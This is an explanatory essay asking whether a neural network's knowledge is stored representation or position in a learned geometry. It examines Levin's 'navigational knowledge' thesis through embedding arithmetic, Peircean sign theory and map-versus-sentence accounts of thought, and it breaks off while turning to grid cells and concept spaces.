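# Is a neural network's knowledge stored representation or position in a geometry?

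## What is the difference between storing a fact and locating it?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, and training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. The best-known examples today are language models, the networks behind chatbots. Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model continues with "Paris", although no programmer entered that fact. So in some sense the network knows that Paris is the capital of France, and people describe this knowledge in two ways. One is that the network stores facts, much as a reference book or a database does. The other is that training produces a space in which concepts have places, and knowing something means getting to the right place, roughly as someone who knows a city can find the station. Ilya Levin calls this second kind of knowing navigational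 knowledge.

Much of the apparent conflict between describing knowledge as stored representation and describing it as position in a geometry comes from treating separate questions as one. Distinguishing those questions requires a few technical concepts.

### Weights, activations and distances

A simple unit in a neural network might receive two numbers, multiply each by a weight, add the results and pass on the sum. With the same weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 5, while the inputs 1 and 1 give 1. Real units also apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum, without which stacking layers would gain nothing. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one use of the network to the next. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry compares the units to neurons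 and the weights to the effects of the synapses between them.

In a layer of two units, the activation on a given input is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 4), which can be plotted as a point on a sheet of graph paper. The sheet represents the layer's state space, which contains every activation pattern the layer could have and has one dimension for each unit. With many units the space is impossible to draw, but the principle is the same. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) examined two language models. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, each point has 4,096 coordinates.

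Words also enter a network as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The vector that a network assigns to a word is the word's embedding. The network's weights include a table with one vector for each word in the vocabulary, and when a word comes in, the network copies its vector from the table into the activations. Later layers change that vector based on the surrounding words, and researchers often call the changed vectors embeddings too.

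There is more than one way to say how close two vectors are. Take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). The ordinary straight-line distance from a to c is about 1.4, and from a to b it is 5. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so a · b = 18 + 32 = 50, while a · c = 12 + 12 = 24. Long vectors get large dot products just by being long. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by both lengths:

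cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

For a and b this gives 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, so they point in exactly the same direction. For a and c it gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. So b is nearer to a by cosine, although c is nearer by distance. Whether two vectors in a network's space count as near therefore depends on which measure is used.

At one step, a network's arithmetic determines whether "storing" or "locating" is the right description. To pick the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for each candidate word, then converts these scores into probabilities.

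### Three ways to hold one fact

A database could store "Paris is the capital of France" as a row with three fields: Paris, capital of, France. A program retrieves the fact by matching symbols. The symbols' appearance doesn't matter, so "item 4071" could replace "France" throughout. This representation is a symbolic description because its parts are discrete and combine by rule, which allows the same "France" to appear in another row about rivers.

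A network could instead hold the fact as a link between two arbitrary codes, or as part of an arrangement of points. The table gives made-up numbers for both.

| Word | Arbitrary code | Position in an arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Spain | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| China | (0, 0, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Paris | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Madrid | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Beijing | (1, 0, 0) | (7, 5) |

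A country's code gives the values of three input units, and a capital's code gives the values of three separate output units, so Spain and Paris can share a pattern. The connections from the first input unit to the second output unit, from the second to the third, and from the third to the first each have a weight of 1, and all other weights are 0. Given France's code, this toy network outputs (0, 1, 0), the code for Paris, so a single weight holds the whole fact that Paris is the capital of France.

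The codes carry no information about the countries. Any two have a dot product of 0 and are the same distance apart, so France is no closer to Spain than to China. In a university lecture, Krishna (2026) illustrates the drawback with a web search. Under codes like these, "motel" and "hotel" have nothing in common, so a search for a Seattle motel misses the pages about Seattle hotels. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call storage by such links associative memory. They contrast it with geometric memory, which stores facts in the arrangement of the embeddings. Capitals are their example of facts without a pattern, for which networks are usually assumed to fall back on lookup.

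In the arrangement, adding (0, 3) to any country's coordinates gives those of its capital, so one offset replaces all the separate links. The arrangement also supports a kind of arithmetic, since Paris − France + China is (2, 4) − (2, 1) + (7, 2) = (7, 5), which is Beijing. And France now lies close to Spain. The arrangement changes what the network stores, but the network still has to store the coordinates, and a trained network stores them in its weights.

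*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) traces this picture to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that concepts are points, relations are difference vectors, and solving an analogy means completing a parallelogram. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained a simple network on news text to predict the words that occur near each word. When they projected its 1,000-dimensional embeddings of countries and capitals onto two dimensions, the capitals lay in roughly the same direction from their countries, though the researchers had not told the network what a capital is. The vector for Madrid − Spain + France was closer to Paris than to any other word.

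*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses word statistics to explain why predicting neighbouring words has this effect. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words turn up nearby. In embeddings built from the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, king − man + woman then equals queen exactly, or approximately if there is noise. The model also accounts for the odd earlier finding that the analogy survives when the word pairs that exemplify it are removed from the text, whereas a database cannot recover a fact once its row is deleted.

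### How far real embeddings depart from the picture

The offset is only approximately constant. The test that Mikolov and colleagues used excludes the three input words from the possible answers, and even so their best versions got only about 61% of the semantic analogies right. In an example from an earlier paper by the same group, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), applying the copper-to-Cu offset to uranium gives plutonium instead of U.

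Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that a correct answer may not depend on the offset. Beijing's vector is already close to China's, so if China itself is barred as an answer, almost any modest step away from China has a fair chance of ending at Beijing. They therefore measured how parallel the offsets are. A constant direction would give an average cosine of 1. For encyclopedic relations, the group that includes capitals, the average in the embeddings of Mikolov's group was about 0.20. When they shuffled the pairs within each relation, so that France might go with Beijing, it fell only to 0.17. Most of the shared direction therefore leads from the region of countries to the region of cities and does not single out Paris. Their score for whether true pairs are more parallel than shuffled ones was 0.56, where chance is 0.50. The encyclopedic group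 also includes relations such as animal sounds, so capitals alone may score higher.

Newer networks give a better fit when the arithmetic is done in the right part of the space. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried sums like Athens − Greece + China on the activations of the language model Llama-2-7b. Raw activations gave the right capital 47% of the time. This rose to 80% after they transformed the activations with weights from the parts of the network that copy word meanings, which filters out information such as spelling. The model does about as well when asked directly for capitals after five worked examples. The candidate answers came only from the words in the task, which is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary.

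Some relations cannot fit a constant offset even in principle. Adding an offset to India's position gives a single point, but India has many languages. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) used a more forgiving test, which allows any pair of linear maps that bring related words together. Across three models, the average error was zero for grammatical relations such as word endings, and between 0.45 and 0.47 for encyclopedic ones. English, which is a language of many countries, fitted India worse than Malayalam did. The poor fit of one-to-many relations is stronger evidence than the zeros, because the error was measured on the same pairs used to fit the maps. With 600 numbers per pair in the smallest model and not many more than a hundred one-to-one pairs per relation, maps this flexible could fit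 a random pairing just as well.

### Place, format and status

Asking whether knowledge is "stored or positional" mixes up three questions: where the knowledge is, what form it takes, and whether it is about anything.

The question of location is whether the knowledge is in the network's lasting weights or in its passing activations. A network that completes "The capital of France is" with no other context must be drawing on its weights. If the prompt opens with a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, and the network answers "Lyon", that answer depends on activations the story produced and is lost when they are. In practice, weights and activations work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers save the activations from "The capital of France is", run the network on "The capital of Germany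 is", and replace one component of the new activations with its saved counterpart. If the output changes to "Paris", the saved component carried information that affected the output, but the swap alone doesn't show whether that information was the answer or only the identity of the country.

Format concerns whether knowledge is encoded as symbolic description or as geometry. Every activation pattern is a point in a state space, so "it's a position" is true of any network, even one with arbitrary codes, whose vectors have positions but function as labels. The substantive claim is that the arrangement itself carries information, with relations among the points matching relations among the things they represent. A position can also be stored. A gazetteer that lists Paris at 48.9° north and 2.4° east, for example, stores a position as an entry.

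Something inside a neural network may represent that Paris is the capital of France, or it may only cause suitable behaviour. The pins in a lock match the notches of its key and let the right key turn, but most people would hesitate to say that the lock represents the key.

An answer to one question leaves the others open. Suppose a researcher establishes that a network's knowledge of capitals is in its weights. The network could still resemble either of the toy networks above, since both give the right answers from weights alone. If the researcher then finds a nearly constant offset in the embeddings, the network might still produce its answers through separate links elsewhere in the weights, and the offset might be a by-product of word statistics of the kind that Korchinski and colleagues derive. Adding the offset would then predict the answers without explaining them. Even proof that the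 network uses the offset would not settle whether the vectors are about France at all. Finding such an arrangement also would not settle where the knowledge is, because a network could in principle build the same one in its activations, for invented countries that appear only in the prompt.

### Two uses of the word "representation"

Philosophers separate a representation's vehicle from its content. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers that is responsible for behaviour. The content is what the vehicle represents. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the toy arrangement, the vector (2, 4) would be a vehicle, and its content, if it has any, would be the city of Paris.

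Describing a network's knowledge geometrically makes it easy to confuse a vehicle, the thing that does the representing, with what it represents. The points for Paris and Beijing are vehicles, and they lie about 5.1 units apart. The cities, which the points may represent, lie about 8,200 kilometres apart. It takes evidence to connect the two distances. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) finds the same confusion in how researchers use the word "feature", which can refer to a neuron or a direction in activation space, but also to a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge.

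Machine-learning researchers use "representation" loosely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the field's ordinary sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Valer and colleagues apply the word to the activation vectors at every layer they study. The loosest sense described in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which the paper reports is fairly common in machine learning, counts any internal state that carries information about something. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Loose usage is practical because researchers can compare encodings and ask which of them suit a task without first settling what a representation really is. But if every informative state counts as a representation, the question of whether a particular informative state is one never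 comes up.

In philosophy, "representation" has a stricter meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry describes representations as semantically evaluable, meaning that one can sensibly ask whether they are true, or accurate, or apply to a given thing. Carrying information is not enough to meet this standard, and philosophers disagree about what else is required. In an example from Millière and Buckner, block letters that spell a word are thrown into a pond, and someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples. The ripples represent the word in the loosest sense but not in the stricter one, however exact the decoding.

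## What does it mean to call a network's knowledge navigational?

Ilya Levin, a computer scientist at the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel, set out the idea of navigational knowledge in three papers in early 2026. The fullest version is in *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), which argues from the mathematics of spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions that knowledge in such spaces is "navigational rather than representational". Most of the mathematics is correct, but it supports weaker conclusions than Levin's, and he rejects something narrower than representation in general.

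### Four properties of high-dimensional spaces

Levin begins with the lengths of random vectors. Suppose each coordinate is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In three dimensions, the vector's length averages about 1.6 and typically varies by about 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in Google's language model BERT-base, the length averages about 27.7 (the square root of 768) but still varies by only about 0.7, so the spread falls from 42% of the average to under 3%. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Distances between random points behave the same way, so a point's farthest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. Levin concludes that distance is no longer a useful way to represent meaning in high dimensions.

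Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a variance of 1/n in n dimensions, or about 0.0013 for 768 dimensions. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of the variance, about 0.036, though Levin uses the variance itself. Even at 0.036, most random pairs are within a few degrees of a right angle. Unrelated concepts are therefore separate by default, and training only has to add the connections. Levin takes alignment between two vectors as a sign that their concepts have something in common.

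High-dimensional spaces also have room for many directions. Three dimensions have only three mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Levin writes that in 768 dimensions it far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is true only if "nearly" is read loosely. If no cosine may exceed 0.2, a 1978 bound by Kabatyansky and Levenshtein, whose work Levin cites, allows fewer than 10³⁰ directions. That is far below the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, but still plenty for any vocabulary.

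Levin needs a fourth property, manifold regularity, because such a large space would be useless if a network could end up anywhere in it. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does, even if it curves overall. Levin holds that meaningful text occupies a thin, smooth surface within the larger space, that nearby points on it have similar meanings, and that a network finds this surface during training. The training examples are separate points, but the surface is continuous, so it includes positions that no example occupied. He attributes a model's capacity for novelty to those positions.

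On this account, knowing a concept means being able to locate it, orient towards it and follow paths along the surface to related concepts. It does not require a symbolic description, such as a definition or a logical formula. In *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026), Levin calls such knowledge positional, because it depends on location, enactive, because it is produced by movement rather than retrieval, and bounded, because the surface limits which movements are possible. He considers navigation a third way of producing knowledge, alongside symbolic reasoning and the recombination of statistical patterns.

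### Distance and angle rank pairs identically

The step from distance to direction fails for vectors of equal length. For vectors of length 1, the law of cosines gives:

distance² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A larger cosine always means a smaller distance, so anyone who ranks pairs by cosine gets exactly the same order as someone who ranks them by distance. The numbers for 768 dimensions are:

| Measure | Average random pair | Typical variation | Pair with a cosine of 0.2 |
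| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.036 | 0.2 |
| Distance | 1.41 | 0.026 | 1.26 |

A cosine of 0.2 is more than five standard deviations from the average, and only about one random pair in a hundred million has a cosine that high. The matching distance is also more than five standard deviations from its average, so if the cosine is a strong signal, the distance is too.

Levin himself uses the law of cosines to show that all distances converge. But near-orthogonality makes the cosines converge too, on 0. The two measures look very different only because he judges distances by their ratio. What matters is the size of a difference compared with the usual variation. In kelvin, a fever of 40°C is only 1% hotter than a normal 37°C, but a thermometer still detects it.

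Distance and cosine can rank vectors differently when their lengths differ, as with (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, 3) earlier. Cosine may then be the better choice, for example if length mostly reflects how common a word is. But that reason depends on the data and applies just as well in two dimensions. Concentration of measure counts against Levin's argument here, because it makes lengths nearly equal and so removes the cases where the choice between distance and cosine matters.

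A more basic problem is that these theorems describe random vectors, while training produces non-random ones. Levin acknowledges that real embeddings don't meet the assumptions exactly, but maintains that the same tendencies show up in practice. If embeddings were random, however, their angles would be as uninformative as their distances. They would make excellent arbitrary codes, because nearly perpendicular labels are hard to confuse. Near-orthogonality therefore suits a network that looks facts up at least as well as one that locates them by position.

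An untrained network's embeddings usually start as random numbers and already have the first three properties, so those properties can't explain what a network learns. In the paper on navigational thinking, Levin says new designs won't make his argument obsolete because it rests on high-dimensional geometry itself. That does make the argument durable, but it also means that nearly all of the explanation has to come from the learned surface.

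### Whether the surface is smooth

Distance still matters in Levin's description of the surface, since nearby points are supposed to have similar meanings. The paper on navigational thinking even treats closeness as a sign of a real relation. Perhaps he means that only short distances are informative. That would be a reasonable view, but then meaning would still depend on distance, not only on direction.

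*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) gives some evidence against smoothness, at least in the input embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words) as it takes them in. The paper tested four open language models by counting how many other tokens lie within a growing distance of a given token. Doubling the distance quadruples the count on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ on a surface of d dimensions. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the count grew as if the surface had about 53 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds of coordinates in each vector.

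If the tokens lay on a gently curving surface, that growth rate would stay steady over short distances. Robinson and colleagues found tokens in all four models around which the rate changed more than chance would explain. Three of the models also failed a looser test, which allows the apparent dimension to fall with distance but not to rise. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or tokens that occur only at the start of a word.

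This counts against a smooth surface of input embeddings but doesn't refute Levin, because a failed test can mean that the surface curves sharply rather than breaks. He is also mostly interested in whole utterances, which a network encodes in the activations of later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities in the input can carry through to the output under certain conditions, but they did not measure the layers in between. Their method also raises a problem for Levin, because it uses only the distances between tokens and could hardly have found this much structure if those distances were all alike.

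### The objections Levin answers

Levin expects critics to call this interpolation, merely filling gaps between known examples. He replies that interpolation requires an existing space, whereas training must first construct one. He adds that the gaps in high dimensions are vast, and that what the model does there depends on context. His point about construction is a good one, since no programmer gave a language model the coordinates of Paris. But the space stays fixed once training ends, and the model then works out values for new points from what it learned at old ones, which is close to the ordinary meaning of interpolation. The process is the same kind when the gaps are large, although success is more impressive.

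Another objection is that the meaning comes from the training text and the geometry adds nothing. Levin grants that the text shapes the surface, but compares the surface to a riverbed, which is carved by water and then guides later water along courses the earlier water never took. Word analogies have been found to survive when the pairs that exemplify them are removed from the training text. This supports a version of Levin's view, because the geometry recovers relations that the remaining text does not state directly, but it does not show whether those relations are true.

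Levin offers two different hypotheses about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods, but tests neither. In his first paper, a model hallucinates when it follows the learned surface correctly but arrives at a point that matches nothing in the world. Following the surface ensures that the output is coherent, but not that it is true. The same process also produces creative ideas, so Levin expects no complete cure. In his paper on navigational thinking, a model hallucinates when it leaves the surface for regions where the training data give no guidance. A monitor that measures how far an activation is from the surface could in principle catch falsehoods that lie off it, but would miss those that lie on it.

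He also considers why anyone should call his account epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and not just the geometry of learned representations. He answers that geometry describes the space, while epistemology studies what the space makes possible. This supports calling the account epistemology, but it gives no reason to think that the vectors are not representations.

### An index is a representation too

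Levin consistently contrasts navigation with symbolic description, but rejecting symbolic description doesn't mean rejecting representation. A photograph of Paris has no grammar and no discrete parts that combine by rule, yet it represents Paris. Calling knowledge navigational also doesn't rule out storage in the weights. In *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026), Levin himself describes the weights as frozen while the inputs vary.

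The theory of signs that Levin adopts leads to the same conclusion. He calls an embedding an index, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994) distinguish signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon stands for its object through a quality of its own, as a portrait does through likeness. An index stands for its object because the object affects it, as the wind turns a weathercock. A symbol depends on a rule or habit of interpretation, as the word "bird" does.

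For Peirce, a sign also needs an interpretant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains as someone's understanding of the link between the sign and its object. In the entry's example, a molehill is a sign of moles because moles make molehills, but it signifies only when someone interprets it. Levin discusses at length how vectors get their positions but says little about who or what interprets them.

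Peirce lists symptoms, diagrams and descriptions among the things that represent, so on his usage, calling an embedding an index makes it a particular kind of representation. Levin credits the idea of indexical AI to Leif Weatherby and Brian Justie, who also saw no conflict between being an index and being a representation. A version of their article forms a chapter of Justie's *The Nonmachinables* (2023), which describes a neural network as a mechanism that "learns representations from data".

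It is less clear whether an embedding is an index at all. Levin argues that no one assigned the word "king" its vector. Training produced the vector from the many contexts in which "king" occurs with words like "queen" and "throne". He concedes that the influence of these contexts is statistical, whereas wind pushes a weathercock physically, but holds that in both cases a real process, rather than a convention, determines the sign.

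However, texts, not kings, determined the position of the vector for "king". By Peirce's test, an index would lose what makes it a sign if its object were removed. A bullet hole is a sign of a shot because without the shot there would be no hole. The word "unicorn" gets its vector by the same process as "king", even though there are no unicorns. The vector for "king" is therefore an index of how people write. It connects to actual kings only indirectly, where the writers were responding to them. Peirce also allows that the things a symbol denotes have some effect on it, but denies that this effect accounts for its meaning. Real kings have influenced how English speakers use the word "king", but the word is still a symbol.

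Levin's idea that position generates meaning fits Peirce's icons better. For Peirce, a diagram is an icon whose parts have relations analogous to those among the parts of its object. The toy arrangement of countries and capitals is such a diagram. Levin sets icons aside because a vector doesn't look like the thing it represents, but Peirce says explicitly that many diagrams don't either. Peirce also thought that studying an icon can reveal truths beyond those used to make it. Levin values something very close to this in the learned surface, which contains more than the examples that produced it.

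An embedding can be both an index, which is causally connected to its object, and an icon, which resembles it. Peirce noted that photographs resemble their objects because the way they are made forces them to, and he doubted that anyone could find a pure index. Similarly, training on text forces an arrangement on the embeddings, and that arrangement may mirror relations in the world. This causal history helps explain why anyone should trust the likeness, but it is the likeness that would let a network get from the embedding for France to the one for Paris.

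### What does the navigating

A forward pass runs an input once through a network's layers, each of which turns one activation vector into the next. A network with 32 layers takes 32 separate steps, each determined by arithmetic, although Levin describes the result as a continuous path along the surface. The activation pattern does move, but navigating normally also involves having a destination, comparing it with the present position and correcting course. A marble in a chute moves without doing any of this, and nothing in the definition of a forward pass requires it either.

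Levin separates generative systems from mere mechanisms such as thermostats because the same prompt can lead to different outputs. In the usual setup, however, the same prompt gives the same probabilities for the next word, and the variety comes from a random draw afterwards. Adding a random draw to a thermostat would vary its output too, without making it navigate.

The threshold-logic paper has a more technical argument. A threshold unit switches on when its weighted sum reaches a set value. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Levin calls such a unit a symbol in low dimensions and an index in high ones. He relies on a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which implies that in many dimensions a single unit can divide a set of points into two classes in almost any way, as long as the number of points is comfortably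 below twice the number of dimensions. Levin extends this up to twice the number of dimensions, where a unit can make only about half of the possible divisions.

But Cover's theorem counts the options available while the weights are still being chosen. Once training has fixed them, every possible input falls on one side of the boundary or the other, whether there are two dimensions or ten thousand. Levin is right that a network with frozen weights can respond very differently to different prompts. The little "and" unit also responds differently to different inputs, so this sensitivity doesn't come from high dimensions or mark a change from symbol to index.

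A model writing a long answer is a better candidate for a navigator than a single forward pass, because each word it produces becomes part of the next input, so it can notice and correct mistakes. We would need experiments to tell whether a given model does this. In the paper on navigational thinking, Levin often has in mind a human learner who tries a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts. He argues that this is more than trial and error because each attempt uses what the last one revealed. In that case the learner, not the network, is navigating in the ordinary sense.

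To call a trained network's knowledge navigational is to say that the network may be able to get from the position of one concept to the positions of related ones, including some that training never paired, because of how the positions are arranged. The weights can still store this arrangement, and the arrangement can still represent something, just as a sailor can navigate with a chart. The claim could be false, and researchers could test it by estimating the step from country to capital using some countries, then applying it to a country whose capital the training text never linked to it. If the network relies on the arrangement, the step should lead close to the right city, whereas a network with only arbitrary codes and separate links would have no basis for finding it.

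## Is a map an alternative to a representation or a kind of one?

The philosopher F. P. Ramsey wrote in his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality* that a belief is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The blog post *The Next Swan* explains that he meant beliefs that people hold in words or images, not habits such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful. Such a belief guides action, as when a hiker who believes that the bridge is just past the mill heads for the mill. Ramsey treated a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous" differently, as a rule for forming beliefs. Someone who follows this rule will regard any arsenic they meet as poisonous.

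David Armstrong took up the comparison of beliefs to maps in 1973, and David Lewis did so in 1994. By then the comparison had become a rival to the idea that people think in sentences.

### Sentences in the head

*Thinking with maps* (2007) points out that philosophers have often assumed that thought closely matches language. Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version, the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thoughts are sentences in an inner language. This need not be a spoken language such as English. A thought has parts, such as one for John and one for loving, and the same parts appear in other thoughts. Fodor argued that this explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John (systematicity), and why there is no end to the new thoughts a person could have (productivity).

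Maps seem to explain both as well as sentences do. Blumson's *Mental Maps* gives the example that anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (two suburbs of Melbourne) can also understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood. Lewis thought sentences differ from maps in that parts of a sentence carry parts of its content. Blumson replies that parts of a map do too, since the bottom half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere.

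David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson saw a different contrast. A sentence divides into words, but a map can be cut into jigsaw pieces in many ways, none of which gives its basic pieces. Blumson thinks maps can still be built up by rule. In his example of contour lines, the rule that each line is a fixed interval above or below its neighbour gives the height of any number of lines. In the same way, one rule gives the meaning of "the father of the father of Annette" and of every longer phrase like it. He concludes that maps and languages have the same kind of structure, so the map picture is no real alternative to Fodor's.

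If maps are systematic and productive, we can't use those properties to tell whether people think in maps or in sentences. But two formats can share these properties and still work very differently. The difference becomes clear when someone has to make a correction.

### Three towns

Suppose Birch is 4 km east of Alder, and Cedar is 3 km north of Birch. By Pythagoras's theorem, Cedar is then 5 km from Alder. A traveller could keep this information as a list of sentences or as three labelled dots on squared paper, with 1 cm for each kilometre. Now she learns that Cedar is really 3 km north of Alder. On the map, she rubs out one dot and redraws it, which has these effects:

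| | Old map | After moving Cedar's dot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder to Birch | 4 km | 4 km |
| Alder to Cedar | 5 km | 3 km |
| Birch to Cedar | 3 km | 5 km |
| Direction from Birch to Cedar | north | roughly north-west |
| Nearest town to Alder | Birch | Cedar |

With the list, she might correct the sentence about Cedar and Birch but leave "Cedar is 5 km from Alder" unchanged, and the list would then contradict itself. She can't make this mistake on the map, because two dots can't be both 3 cm and 5 cm apart. A map of 100 towns shows 4,950 distances, and moving one dot can change 99 of them.

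*Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp 2018) treats this automatic updating as central to how maps work. A map uses spatial relations among marks to represent spatial relations among things, so moving one mark changes how the map relates it to all the others. Camp quotes Michael Rescorla's similar point that the relations among a map's markers themselves have content, so the map's geometry isn't one more item to list beside the markers.

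A list of coordinates resembles both a set of sentences and a map. "Alder (0, 0), Birch (4, 0), Cedar (4, 3)" amounts to three short sentences, yet changing Cedar's entry to (0, 3) also changes the distances a reader would calculate from Cedar to Alder and Birch. Camp accepts that treating maps as lists of this kind can get their truth conditions right, but objects that the distances must be inferred from a list, whereas a map already contains them. With a paper map the difference is slight, since a reader still has to measure the distances.

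Camp allows that brains and machines could contain maps with no literal spatial layout, as long as the elements really stand in suitable relations and changing those relations automatically produces a matching change in what the map represents. By that standard, containing coordinates isn't enough to make a table of embeddings a map.

### "Not", "or" and "every"

Maps use layout to show where things are, which makes them easy to correct but limits what they can express. Putting a mark at a place always means that a particular thing is there. A sentence can link almost any subject to almost any property, so "Alder owes Birch money" is easy to write, but a map has no natural way to show it.

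Maps have no ordinary mark for "not", so cartographers use blank space to show that something is absent. If a published road map shows no town at some spot, readers conclude there isn't one. Camp notes that this works less well for rough sketches. Someone who draws the route from a hotel to a party and marks one petrol station isn't denying that there are others. A blank can therefore mean that nothing is there or only that nobody recorded anything.

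"Or" is harder to show on a map. If the traveller knows only that Cedar is north of Alder or north of Birch, she has nowhere to put Cedar's dot, and drawing it in both places would show two towns. She could use striped dots for alternatives, but then the stripes, rather than the layout, would express "or".

General claims are also hard to show on a map. The mapmaker can mark a well at each of the three towns, but this shows that every town has a well only if readers assume the map leaves no town out. To show that some town has a well, she must choose which town to mark. This fits Ramsey's decision to treat laws as rules rather than as further parts of the map.

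Camp and Blumson disagree partly because they have different standards for language-like structure. Blumson requires only reusable parts and rules that can be applied repeatedly. Camp also requires a way of combining parts that works for almost any content and treats the parts differently, so that "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob". Camp's standard is more useful here because it helps explain why some claims are easy to express in sentences but hard to express in maps.

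### How a map can be wrong

Both philosophers accept that maps represent. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, as the stricter philosophical sense of "representation" requires. We need a definition to say exactly when a map is inaccurate.

Take a set of states, such as the dots, with a relation R among them, and a domain, such as the towns, with a relation S. Let f be a mapping that assigns each state to something in the domain. It is a structural correspondence if, for any two states a and b:

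a R b exactly when f(a) S f(b)

For example, R could be "is to the left of" on the paper and S could be "is west of" on the ground. Relations among three things, such as "a is closer to b than to c", work the same way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, emphasises that R and S need not be the same relation. Only the pattern has to match, and in practice the match is usually approximate.

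The traveller's old map was wrong because Alder's dot was to the left of Cedar's, although Alder is not west of Cedar. This is an error only because the labels determine which dot stands for which town. If a reader swapped the labels for Alder and Birch, the old map would correctly show 4 km between those two towns, 3 km from Alder to Cedar and 5 km from Birch to Cedar, although east and west would be reversed. If f were whichever mapping fits best, a map could hardly ever be wrong.

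So something other than fit has to determine the mapping. Labels do this for a paper map, but no one is there to read labels on an inner map. Correspondences are also so easy to find that fit alone would make almost anything a representation. Williams describes broad agreement that the system must exploit the correspondence. The system must have a task, such as reaching a goal, and its success must depend on how well the inner structure matches the world. An error in the map then has practical consequences, such as a rat taking a wrong turn.

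### Maps in the brain

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that a rat in a maze learns a cognitive map of its surroundings as well as a series of turns. In one experiment, his group trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered them many new ones that fanned out from the same starting area. The path the rats chose most often led almost straight to where the food had been. However, a lamp near the food may have guided them, so they could have chosen that path without a map.

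Recordings from neurons gave more direct evidence, which Moser (2014) reviews. Place cells, first described in the 1970s, are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire when an animal is at a particular location. More than 30 years later, researchers discovered grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the space available to the animal.

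Place cells are perhaps the most famous example of a structural correspondence in the brain. Williams explains that the cells for two adjacent places tend to have strong connections and to be active together, so R is joint activity and S is closeness. In several models of route planning, the brain exploits this correspondence by running the network while the animal isn't moving, to find the shortest way to a goal. The mapping from cells to places also changes with the surroundings. According to Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Strange Geometry of Thought* (2019), where a cell fires in one enclosure doesn't predict where it fires in another.

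Connections between cells don't update the way dots on paper do, though. Changing one connection can leave the others as they were, so together they could imply distances that are impossible on a flat surface. In this respect they are closer to the traveller's list of sentences.

### From places to birds

Bellmund, Gärdenfors, Moser and Doeller proposed in 2018 that the brain also uses this spatial system to organise knowledge that isn't about places. An important piece of evidence was a 2016 experiment in which Constantinescu and colleagues looked for signs of grid cells while people thought about birds.

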